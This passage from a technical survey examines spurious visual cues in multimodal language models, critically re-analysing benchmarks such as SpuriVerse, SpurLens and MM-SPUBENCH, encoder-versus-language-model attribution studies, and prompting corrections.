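Only backgrounds and co-occurring objects are clearly spurious cues, like the street around a hydrant. A banana's colour and a fruit's shape belong to the object itself, so a model that fails on a green banana may have learned too narrow a range of bananas without relying on their surroundings.

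Among the other models, GPT-4o scored 78.0 per cent overall and InternVL, the best open model, scored 77.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored much lower, at 58.1. Five open models with language models of about 7 billion parameters scored between 22.6 and 33.7 per cent, so close to guessing that their results provide almost no evidence about particular cues.

In the paper's tables, all six closed models scored between 5 and 11 points below their own averages on the colour questions. Only four models, all among the five near guessing level, scored above their averages, by less than three points. The paper's text says models did better on backgrounds and colour than on other types, but these results contradict the claim about colour.

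Five of the six closed models did best on co-occurring objects, and the sixth came within a tenth of a point of doing so. This doesn't show that they resist such cues, because each type of cue is tested on different images. A boot in a cluttered bathroom may be easier to identify than a car seen from above. Some groups are also very small. The closed models' scores for lighting are all multiples of 1/53, which implies about 53 questions, so one answer changes the score by almost two points.

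Choosing images by one encoder's errors affects some models more than others. LLaVA-1.5 uses that encoder, while a model with a different encoder may find many of the same images easy. The selection could therefore explain part of the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and the closed models, although LLaVA models scored much higher with larger language models.

### The revised version and newer scores

A revised version of the benchmark, published in the 2026 proceedings of the data-mining conference KDD, adds human verification and a second measure, Conditional Generation Likelihood Advantage. As the name indicates, this measure depends on how likely the model is to generate particular outputs under given conditions, not only on which option it picks.

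Accuracy treats a narrow success and a confident one alike. Suppose one model gives "footwear object" a probability of 0.40 and "container for liquids" 0.35, while another gives them 0.95 and 0.01. Both answers are correct. A simple likelihood comparison, which is not necessarily the published formula, would be

advantage = log( p(core answer | image, question) / p(spurious answer | image, question) )

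This gives 0.13 for the first model and 4.55 for the second, so the first model could easily change its answer if the bathroom were slightly more prominent. Such comparisons can mislead because a language model may assign one phrase a higher probability than another regardless of the image. Repeating the calculation without the image would show how much of the advantage comes from the wording.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports newer accuracy scores for three small open models, measured before its correction was applied. LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 59.7 per cent, Qwen3-VL-8B 73.8 and Qwen3.5-9B 60.1.

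The score for LLaVA-1.6-7B is 27 points higher than the 32.6 per cent reported in 2024. The two tests may have used different prompts, versions of the questions or language models (LLaVA-1.6-7B is available with more than one). A gap this large makes it unsafe to compare the 2024 scores with newer ones. It also suggests that the low scores of some small models in 2024 had little to do with spurious cues. The test set-up could likewise explain why Qwen3.5-9B scored almost 14 points below Qwen3-VL-8B despite being newer. None of the three scores shows how a much larger model would do.

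### From 55,911 questions to 124 correlations

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from the errors of a complete MLLM instead of an encoder, and checked much more carefully what had caused them. Their main example is a picture of someone holding an umbrella in sunshine. The umbrella may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy, although the sunlight is plain to see. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

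1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing VQA sets and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o reviewed these errors, attributed 1,717 of them to spurious cues and named the likely cues. Two members of the team then checked each case, corrected the cues where necessary, and kept 194.
3. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene in which the original answer would be correct, one with the cue and one without it. In the example, both scenes are sunny but only one has an umbrella.
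4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all twenty pictures. A case stayed in the set if

max over the three models of (accuracy without the cue − accuracy with the cue) ≥ 30 percentage points

This left 124 cases. SpuriVerse consists of their original images and the ten generated pictures with the cue for each, 1,364 questions in all.

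The human reviewers rejected almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's diagnoses. This is a reason to distrust the cue types in the first version of *MM-SPUBENCH*, which also came from a GPT-4 model and were checked less strictly. The 124 cases are 1.1 per cent of GPT-4o's errors, but this is not an estimate of the share that spurious cues cause, because GPT-4o may have overlooked many cues when it reviewed its own answers, and the later steps could also have removed genuine cases.

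Some cases may have passed the last step by luck, because a 30-point gap is only three pictures out of ten. If the cue had no effect and a model were right 70 per cent of the time on both sets of pictures, it would still show a gap of at least 30 points about 11 per cent of the time. At least one of three independent models would do so about 30 per cent of the time. But 124 of the 194 cases (64 per cent) passed, so luck can't explain most of the set.

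Yang and colleagues sorted the correlations into six categories with the help of GPT-4.5. About a third (33.1 per cent) involve objects that often occur together, such as ski poles that make a person on foot look like a skier. Others involve context, such as a lake that makes a person beside it seem wet. The largest category, with 37.1 per cent, is "visual predominance". In the example, the question is about someone sitting in a corner, but the model describes the more conspicuous person jumping in the middle. Neither this error nor the example of "visual resemblance", mistaking a mannequin for a human being, requires a correlation in the training data, so SpuriVerse covers more than spurious correlations.

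### Scores below chance

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of all 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample of 1,240 from the same four VQA sets.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.1 | 45.0 | 80.7 |
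| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5 | 36.7 | 79.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 71.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1 | 35.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1 | 43.3 | 78.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 25.3 | 29.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8 | 40.2 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 | 24.0 | 75.6 |
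| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

The paper's results table lists the best score on the original images, 35.0 per cent, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its text attributes that score to two other models.

GPT-4o's score of 17.3 per cent is low because the set contains only questions that it answered wrongly during the selection. When it answered them again, it got about 21 of the 124 right. If its first answers had been unlucky guesses, it would have scored around 40 per cent the second time, so most of the errors are repeatable. But the score can't be used to judge how often GPT-4o is misled by spurious cues.

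The selection didn't use the other 14 models' answers to the original images, but it did use answers to the generated images from two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max, to help determine which cases to keep. All 14 scored below chance. If their errors had been unrelated to GPT-4o's, they would have scored about as well as on ordinary questions, between 68 and 85 per cent. Even a model that can't make out the image and guesses should get about 40 per cent, so these models must often choose the same wrong option as GPT-4o.

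A shared spurious cue would explain this, but so would a mistake in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will appear to fail on it, though the human reviewers should have removed most such questions. The models might also share weaknesses that have nothing to do with cues, such as trouble with small objects. Researchers could test for this by giving the 14 models a random sample of GPT-4o's errors that had no diagnosed cue. If the models scored 30 per cent on those as well, the low scores on SpuriVerse would show only that MLLMs tend to fail on the same questions.

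With 124 questions, a score near 35 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B is not clearly below chance and the order of the leading models is uncertain.

The generated images are better evidence because people checked each scene against the intended answer. GPT-4o rose from last place to third on these images. GPT-4o-mini came last at 24.0 per cent, and its resemblance to GPT-4o can't be the reason, since GPT-4o scored 47.2 per cent. Even o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, were right only about half the time, compared with about 84 per cent on ordinary questions.

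Selection still affects the results for generated images, though less strongly. In the last step, Yang and colleagues kept a case only if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max did much worse on the pictures with the cue, which lowers the scores of those three models in particular. For the other models, the difference between scores on pictures with and without the cue would fairly measure its effect. The pictures without the cue exist, but the published scores leave them out. Comparing the scores with those on ordinary questions is a weaker measure, because the questions differ and models may find generated pictures harder than photographs.

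Yang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions so that the wrong answer linked to the cue would always be among the options. This makes errors easy to interpret but may also cause some of them, since a model that would have described the scene as sunny might pick "rainy" when it is offered as an option. Open questions could also reveal associations that the options don't cover. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they may have found mainly the correlations GPT-4o learned, because they started from its errors.

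As with Causal-HalBench, the scores don't show whether the encoder or the language model is at fault.

### Spurious cues in tests of gender bias

Spurious cues can also distort tests of other problems, such as gender bias. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025) examines the image sets used in these tests. If the women in such a set appear mostly indoors and the men mostly outdoors, a model that makes more mistakes on indoor photographs will be less accurate for women, even if gender has no effect on its answers.

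Hirota tested for such effects by altering features of the images and measuring the bias again. Large changes in lighting, which has no strong link with gender, made little difference to the measured bias, but changes to features that correlate with gender affected it strongly. Hirota concludes that current benchmarks capture how models respond to these features and don't accurately measure gender bias.

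That conclusion depends partly on what counts as gender bias. If a model associates kitchens with women, blurring the kitchen will change its answers, but the association is arguably part of the bias that the benchmark should detect. The finding is more damaging to comparisons between models, since one model may have a higher bias score than another only because it is more sensitive to backgrounds.

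Better image sets are hard to build because features such as colour and background are difficult to label completely and to balance between men and women, and image generators can add their own biases. SpuriVerse depends on generated pictures, so it could have a similar problem. A generator that has learned to associate umbrellas with rain may darken the sky slightly whenever it draws an umbrella, which would make "rainy" a more reasonable answer. The human checkers should have caught obvious cases, but they could easily have missed a slightly darker sky.

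## Where the bias lies: image encoder, connector or language model

The tests so far score only the model's final answer, so they can't show whether a model missed a hydrant because the encoder failed to represent it or because the language model did not use that information. To find the cause, researchers have examined the vectors inside the model, compared each model with its own image encoder, and changed one component while keeping the others fixed.

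### A classifier trained on the image vectors

Hosseini and colleagues, who developed SpurLens, looked for bias at a point before the language model does any work. They ran the HardImageNet photographs through the vision part of Qwen2-VL and averaged all the vectors of each photograph into one. For each of the 15 classes, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal vectors. For howler monkeys, for example, the probe computes

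p(howler monkey | v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

where v is the averaged vector, and training adjusts the weights w and b. They kept the photographs with the most and the fewest spurious cues out of the training data, then measured the difference in the probe's accuracy between these two sets.

The probes' average gap was close to the full model's. In the most direct comparison, with 50 photographs in each set, the gap was 8.2 points for the probes and 5.8 for Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues call the encoder "largely responsible" for the bias in one place and "partially responsible" in another.

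The weaker wording fits the results better. Across the 15 classes, the probes' gaps had a Pearson correlation of only 0.25 with Qwen2-VL's, and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.48. With so few classes, the 95 per cent interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the gaps could be unrelated or fairly closely related. Chance variation in the measured gaps also weakens the correlation. If a model recognises 98 per cent of the objects with the cue and 92 per cent without it, chance alone gives the measured gap a standard deviation of about 4 points.

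The probes may also have learned some of the bias during their own training. Branches usually surround howler monkeys but not gymnastic horizontal bars, another HardImageNet class. A probe can therefore use branches to tell the two classes apart, even if the encoder records the monkey and the branches separately and perfectly. The linear classifier of Puli and colleagues learned to depend on such a cue, although another feature always gave the correct label. Hosseini and colleagues found that larger training sets made the probes more accurate and reduced their gaps, so the size of the gap depends partly on the probe's training.

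Averaging the patch vectors probably makes the bias worse. An object that fills 35 of 576 patches supplies 6 per cent of the average, and its surroundings supply the rest. The language model receives the vectors separately and can give more weight to those at the object's position.

The probes also do not isolate the encoder. Hosseini and colleagues describe the probes' input vectors as the encoder's, but almost certainly took them after the connector. These vectors have 3,584 numbers, the same width as those in Qwen2-VL's 7-billion-parameter language model, whereas the encoder's own vectors have 1,280. The connector joins four neighbouring encoder vectors end to end, making 5,120 numbers, and uses a small network to convert these into one vector of 3,584. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports vectors of 2,048 numbers after the same step in a smaller related model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which also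 matches the width of its language model.

The probes' gap could therefore come from the encoder, the connector or the probes' own training. Placing probes on both sides of the connector would help separate the first two. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Response Wide Shut?* to study basic visual skills, training probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model. They then compared the probes' predictions with the model's answers.

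### Images that CLIP confuses

The idea that MLLMs inherit the faults of their encoders owes much to Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), whose findings in *Eyes Wide Shut?* also motivated the argument in *MM-SPUBENCH*. They searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes similarly (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions, does not (below 0.6). One such pair might show a dog facing left in one image and right in the other.

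Tong and colleagues wrote 300 questions about 150 of these pairs, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?", and gave credit only when a model answered correctly for both images in a pair. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4V scored 38.7 per cent and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7 per cent. People answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly.

Tong and colleagues then sorted the questions into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP on image pairs of each type. Across the nine types, CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with LLaVA-1.5's and 0.71 with InstructBLIP's. Both models use CLIP-type encoders, and the researchers conclude that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the models.

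But the correlation was also 0.79 for Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, two closed models from Google whose encoders aren't public. Some types of question may be hard for any model. A correlation over nine points is also imprecise. For InstructBLIP, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

To check whether the language model caused the errors, Tong and colleagues swapped the order of the answer options for GPT-4V. Its score hardly changed, and they took this as further evidence that the encoder was at fault. The result makes a preference for the first or second option an unlikely cause of the errors, but the swap doesn't test whether the language model ignores the image. A model that gave the same answer to both images of a pair would fail whichever option came first.

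The questions also test details that CLIP tends to overlook, not the effect of misleading surroundings. They support the claim that an encoder can limit the whole model, but an encoder that is poor at telling left from right does not necessarily rely on streets to recognise hydrants.

### Shape and texture with and without the language model

A more direct test of inheritance is to give the same images to an MLLM and to its encoder alone. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, did this with 1,200 pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The models chose from 16 classes. The measure is

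shape bias = answers by shape / (answers by shape + answers by texture)

Shape bias is 96 per cent in people, about 60 per cent in a CLIP ViT-L/14 and 22 per cent in an ordinary ResNet-50. The table compares each of eight MLLMs with its own image encoder. The first five models all use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in shape bias.

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in shape bias (points) | Error consistency (%) |
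|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −3.0 | +1.5 | 76.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −3.5 | +4.2* | 73.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −1.1 | −0.2 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | −0.3 | −2.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −9.9 | −3.9* | 67.1 |
| InstructBLIP, FLAN-T5-XL | −6.8 | +1.8 | 73.7 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | −14.4 | +7.4* | 78.7 |
| Emu2-Chat | −11.1 | −9.5* | 61.0 |

Gavrikov and colleagues emphasise that the models differ from their encoders, and conclude that "the actual biasing happens in the LLM". Their results can also be read as showing that the models stay close to their encoders. With three further models that they tested included, the eleven changes in shape bias average almost exactly zero, and only four are significant. The typical change is about 3 points in either direction, far less than the difference between a ResNet-50 and CLIP.

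Error consistency measures how often two models fail on the same images, after correcting for agreement by chance. Gavrikov and colleagues infer from the highest value, 78.7 per cent, that at least 20 per cent of the decisions could differ from the encoder's. But the measure is not the share of decisions that agree. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both models answer by shape about half the time, they would agree on about half the images by chance. A κ of 0.787 then means that they agree on about 89 per cent of the images.

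They also found that three MLLMs assigned almost all their confidence to one answer, either the shape or the texture. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, shape and texture were the two most likely answers in only 17.7 per cent of cases. This shows that the language model's output strongly favours one cue, but not where that preference came from. A slight advantage for one cue in the encoder's vectors could lead to equally confident answers.

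Changing the question gives better evidence of the language model's role. Asking explicitly about shape or texture moved the shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. The image vectors in these models don't depend on the wording of the question, so they must contain both cues, and the language model must have some control over which one it uses.

Shape and texture both belong to the object, however. A model might inherit its encoder's preference between them and still handle backgrounds differently.

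### Removing the object, or the whole picture

Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether models report objects removed from the input. Using the object outlines that come with COCO and HardImageNet, they deleted every patch that contained part of the object before the encoder processed the image, so information from those patches could not spread to others. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers to questions about the missing object with the spurious cue, without it, and for an entirely black image.

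| Image | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, object deleted, cue present | 35.3 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
| COCO, object deleted, cue absent | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| HardImageNet, object deleted, cue present | 50.2 | 31.5 | 45.7 |
| HardImageNet, object deleted, cue absent | 37.2 | 20.4 | 34.6 |
| Black image, COCO objects | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Black image, HardImageNet objects | 6.6 | 4.9 | 0.0 |

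On COCO, these rates are roughly two to three times as high as for ordinary photographs that contain the cue but not the object. One reason may be that the remaining scene is the kind in which the object appears. Another may be that, as Hosseini and colleagues point out, models never see images with missing patches in training.

The missing patches could also reveal the object, because each patch vector carries information about its position and the gap in the grid therefore has roughly the object's outline. Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with one such image, and it reported nothing wrong. When they painted the object black instead, it described the silhouette of an animal. One example can't show that a model never uses the gap, but painting the object black raised Llama 3.2's hallucination rate on HardImageNet with the cue from 31.5 to 44.0 per cent, so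 a clear silhouette probably matters more.

High rates after deletion could come from either the encoder or the language model. The street is still in the picture, so the encoder could represent it as a place with a hydrant, or the language model could infer the hydrant from it.

When Qwen2-VL answers "yes" to a question about a black image, it can't be relying on anything in a scene, and Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the bias does not depend only on visual features. But these answers seem to depend on the wording of the question. In a separate test, they disappeared when the researchers took the majority vote over three wordings.

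Tests with black images also measure only a general tendency to answer "yes". LLaVA-1.6 never reported an object in a black image, but it reported absent objects in 21.8 per cent of ordinary COCO photographs with the cue. Its language model could still be responsible, because an association between streets and hydrants only affects the answer when the input shows or describes a street. A more direct test of that association would be to describe the street in words, without an image, and ask whether there is likely to be a hydrant.

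### One encoder, several language models

Five MLLMs with the same CLIP encoder scored very differently on *MM-SPUBENCH*, which suggests that the encoder alone doesn't determine how strongly an MLLM depends on spurious cues. LLaVA-1.5 scored 33.7 per cent with a 7B language model and 50.1 per cent with a 13B one. LLaVA-1.6 scored 32.6, 50.1 and 74.7 per cent with 7B, 13B and 34B language models.

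A small language model may fail for a more ordinary reason, such as not replying with one of the four options. *MM-SPUBENCH* used separate prompts for different models to help them reply in this form, which suggests that some had trouble doing so. If LLaVA-1.5-7B chose as well as the 13B version but a third of its replies were unusable and counted as wrong, it would score about 33 per cent, close to its actual score. LLaVA-1.6-7B later scored 59.7 per cent, almost twice its original score, which also suggests that the test set-up affected the results.

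The shape and texture test is a useful comparison because it also used multiple-choice questions. On it, the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 had almost the same accuracy, and LLaVA-1.6 did worst with its largest language model. The larger models' advantage on *MM-SPUBENCH* may therefore come from understanding more complicated questions, such as one about an item "next to the hygiene products", and probably not from being better in general at recognising objects from the same vectors.

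Tong and colleagues also compare LLaVA with LLaVA-1.5, which has the same encoder but a different connector, different training data and a different version of the language model. At the same resolution, LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7 per cent on their image pairs, against 6.0 for LLaVA. On POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, accuracy rose from 50.1 to 85.9 per cent.

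A model that always answered "yes" would score 50 per cent on POPE, as the original LLaVA did, so LLaVA may hardly have used the image on this test. Its poor score is weak evidence about CLIP's vectors, which were good enough for 85.9 per cent once the later parts had changed. The changes to the connector, the language model and the data together made a large difference, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

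### Information that the model has but doesn't use

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared MLLMs with their image encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and finding the point in one image that matches a marked point in another. Reading the answers directly from the encoder's vectors worked much better than asking the MLLM, which often did little better than guessing.

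Fu and colleagues considered three explanations. The vectors might lose information as they pass through the model, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. The prompts might be poor, but adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. The remaining explanation was that the language model used the information poorly. When they trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, training the language model improved the results most. Before this training, the models' answers also resembled those they gave without an image.

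Training the language model may help most partly because it usually has many times more weights to adjust than the other parts. The improvement shows that the language model can learn to use the vectors, but not that the encoder presented the information well.

Fu and colleagues' tasks are also unusual because a point on a surface has no name. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) finds that MLLMs do much better on things they can name than on things they can't, even when probes find enough information about both. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. Hydrants already have a name, so less information about them may be lost between encoder and answer than in Fu and colleagues' tasks.

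In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied questions closer to everyday use, such as the colour of a traffic light. At each layer of the language model, they converted the image vectors into a ranking of words, using the output layer that normally produces the model's next word. If "red" ranked above the other colours at the position of a red traffic light, they counted this as evidence that the model had encoded the right answer. One probe combined the rankings from all layers, and a second checked whether the model had encoded the object itself.

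The probes found the necessary information in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Since probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let u be the share of errors in which the information is present, d the share in which the probes find nothing, and n the probability that they find nothing when the information is truly absent. Errors without the information contribute (1 − u)n to d, so

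d ≥ (1 − u)n, and therefore u ≥ 1 − d/n

Since n can't be observed directly, Veikherman and colleagues estimate it by making the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and counting how often the probes then fail to detect it. A blurred object still leaves some information, so this estimate should be too low, which makes the bound more cautious. If the assumption about blurring is right, the bounds are 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

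*Anchored, Not Graded* also finds that the image vectors record the slant of a surface about as well as a separate vision model does, though the MLLM's answers don't reflect it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) similarly concludes that MLLMs from four families contain reliable visual evidence that they underuse.

The encoder can still contribute to an error when its vectors contain information that the language model doesn't use. Suppose a photograph shows a hydrant in a living room, and the model is asked whether there is a hydrant. In the encoder's vectors, the hydrant's shape contributes +1 to the answer "yes" and the living room contributes −3. A language model that adds the two gets −2 and answers "no". A probe that has learned to ignore the room finds the +1, so the error counts as a failure to use the information. But if the encoder had recorded the shape as +4, the same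 language model would have answered correctly.

A weakness in the encoder need not reach the answer. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three MLLMs with CLIP-based encoders. They limited how much information the image vectors could take in from one another, so each vector had less context. The language model largely made up for this.

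### Chickens with three legs

Language models learn from text that chickens have two legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such knowledge overrides the image. They edited pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. They also altered flags, chessboards, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids with one cell that broke the pattern.

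The five models were among the leading ones of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and only 1.01 per cent for birds with three legs. They gave the answer that would have been right for the familiar version in 75.70 per cent of cases, or about nine in ten of their errors, so they weren't just miscounting at random.

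The perfect scores on the unedited pictures show that the models know how many legs a chicken has, but not that they can count legs, because remembering the usual number would give the same score.

Vo and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to knowledge from text. Their evidence includes a further drop in accuracy of 2 to 6 points when they added the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the image. This is small compared with the fall from 100 to 17 per cent, but the models had mostly recognised the subject already, so the name may have added little information.

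Some of the bias could come from the encoder. An encoder that has seen many chickens with two legs may give a chicken with three almost the same vectors. The CLIP encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 got only 20 per cent of Tong and colleagues' counting pairs right. Vo and colleagues couldn't check for this in the five models they tested, which are all closed. Those models also often described the odd cell in a grid as if it followed the pattern around it. Memory can't fully explain these errors, because the grids were new and no model could have known them from text.

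When Vo and colleagues blanked out the background, accuracy rose by 21.09 points. They conclude that the background prompts the models to give the familiar answer. Blanking it out may also make the stripes or legs easier to find and count, which would help even a model without this bias.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) examines a similar question with optical illusions. Many models gave the same answer after an edit that should have reversed it. The paper lists several possible causes, including image vectors that mix different features, knowledge from text that dominates the image, and low resolution. An unchanged answer is compatible with all of them.

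### Swapping the encoder

The most informative experiment would build several MLLMs that differ only in their encoder, then compare their Spurious Gaps on the same photographs. A second language model would show whether the effect of the encoder depends on what comes after it. The following gaps, in percentage points, are invented:

| | Language model 1 | Language model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 16 | 6 |
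| Encoder B | 8 | 5 |

Replacing encoder A with encoder B might halve the gap with language model 1 but barely change it with language model 2, because language model 2 relies less on the cue with either encoder. No single percentage could then describe how much of the bias comes from the encoder.

In an early version of the swap, Tong and colleagues trained LLaVA with CLIP, with DINOv2 and with weighted mixtures of the two encoders' vectors, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. The table gives the scores on their image pairs and on a test of how well the model follows instructions.

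| Share of DINOv2 | Image pairs | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (CLIP only) | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 100% (DINOv2 only) | 13.4 | 68.5 |

The encoder clearly affects the answers, but the comparison favours DINOv2 because Tong and colleagues chose image pairs that DINOv2 could tell apart and CLIP couldn't. DINOv2 also made the model worse at following instructions, perhaps because it was trained without captions, which makes its vectors harder to connect to words.

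They then gave the language model both sets of vectors, alternating between them. For LLaVA-1.5 at 336 pixels, the score on the image pairs rose from 24.7 to 31.3 per cent, but accuracy on POPE rose only from 85.9 to 86.7. Adding vectors that better capture the details CLIP misses therefore had little effect on object hallucination, at least on this test. The language model also received twice as many image vectors, so the encoder was not the only thing that changed.

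More recent studies compare a wider range of encoders. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) changes only the encoder in a design with a small connector and the language model Vicuna-7B. *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2026) puts 18 encoders through the full training process and finds that an encoder's own ability isn't enough to predict how good the resulting MLLM will be, because the structure of the encoder's vectors must also suit the language model.

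This compatibility makes any encoder swap harder to interpret. The connector has to learn new weights for each encoder, so researchers can keep only its design and training data the same. If the gap shrinks with a new encoder, this may be because the encoder depends less on streets or because the connector can translate its vectors more easily. Probes before and after the connector would help to tell these explanations apart.

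SpurLens selects a separate cue for each model, so a fair encoder swap needs cues and photographs chosen without using either model's answers. It also needs several training runs per encoder, because two runs with the same encoder may produce different gaps by chance.

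## Corrections that leave the model's weights alone

Swapping an encoder requires retraining at least the connector, and most MLLM users can't retrain any part of the model. They can still change the prompt or crop the image. With an open model, they can also change the calculation that leads from the image to the answer.

### Five other ways to ask the question

Hosseini and colleagues, who developed SpurLens, tried five alternatives to a plain yes/no question about an object. They tested Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-1.6.

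- Majority vote: the model answers three wordings of the question, and the most common answer counts.
- Description first: the model describes the most prominent objects, then answers.
- Attention to details: the model describes all objects, looks for details that confirm they are there, and watches for misleading backgrounds before it answers.
- List of cues: the same instructions, plus GPT-4's list of possible spurious cues for the object.
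- Strongest cue: a short warning about the one cue with the largest effect in the SpurLens tests.

They measured recognition on HardImageNet and hallucination on Spurious ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers from LLaVA-1.6.

| Prompt | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 91.4 | 85.2 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote | 92.4 | 86.4 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
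| Description first | 89.3 | 72.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Attention to details | 99.2 | 91.2 | 24.6 | 5.8 |
| List of cues | 94.8 | 81.2 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| Strongest cue | 89.6 | 82.7 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

Having the model describe the image first more than halved hallucinations on images with the cue, but recognition without the cue fell by 13 points. Hallucination and recognition rates both fell, with and without the cue, so the model became more reluctant to answer "yes" in general. It may leave small objects out of its description because they don't count as prominent, and then tend to deny that they are there. Recognition fell much less when the cue was present, so the recognition gap grew from 6.2 to 17.3 points.

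The instructions to pay attention to details had the opposite effect and raised all four rates. This may be partly because asking the model to look for details that confirm an object's presence suggests that the object is there. Adding the list of cues to the same instructions brought hallucinations back down to 11.1 per cent, but it also lowered recognition without the cue from 91.2 to 81.2 per cent. The list had an even stronger effect on Llama 3.2, whose recognition fell from 95.6 to 73.3 per cent on images that contained both the object and the cue.

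When Qwen2-VL was prompted to pay attention to details, its hallucinations on images with the cue rose from 9.5 to 16.4 per cent, while the other three rates fell slightly. This is more than a shift in the balance between "yes" and "no", and the prompt seems to have made this model rely more on the cue.

The majority vote was the only strategy that improved all four rates in all three models, but the gains were small. LLaVA-1.6 failed on 14.8 per cent of the objects without a cue, averaged across wordings, and the majority vote reduced this to 13.6 per cent. If the errors had been independent across wordings, the vote would have reduced it to about 6 per cent, so the model mostly makes the same mistakes however the question is worded.

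When the prompt named the strongest cue, the recognition gap grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points in Qwen2-VL and from 6.2 to 6.9 in LLaVA-1.6, and shrank from 10.4 to 9.6 in Llama 3.2. This prompt should have had the best chance of success, because Hosseini and colleagues had identified the cue on the same images. They conclude that the bias is too fundamental for prompting to remove. Their results support this for the five prompts they tested and for models with 7 to 11 billion parameters.

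### A warning about the answer options

Yang and colleagues tried two prompts on SpuriVerse, their set of multiple-choice questions built from GPT-4o's errors. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the other, they warned it that spurious features in the image might be associated with some of the options, and told it to describe these features and then answer without using them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 40.7.

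| Model and prompt | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 16.1 | 42.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.0 | 48.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o, warning | 41.9 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, direct | 35.5 | 29.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, step by step | 33.1 | 38.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, warning | 50.0 | 52.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | 37.9 | 41.8 | 70.2 |
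| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step by step | 37.9 | 48.8 | 74.7 |
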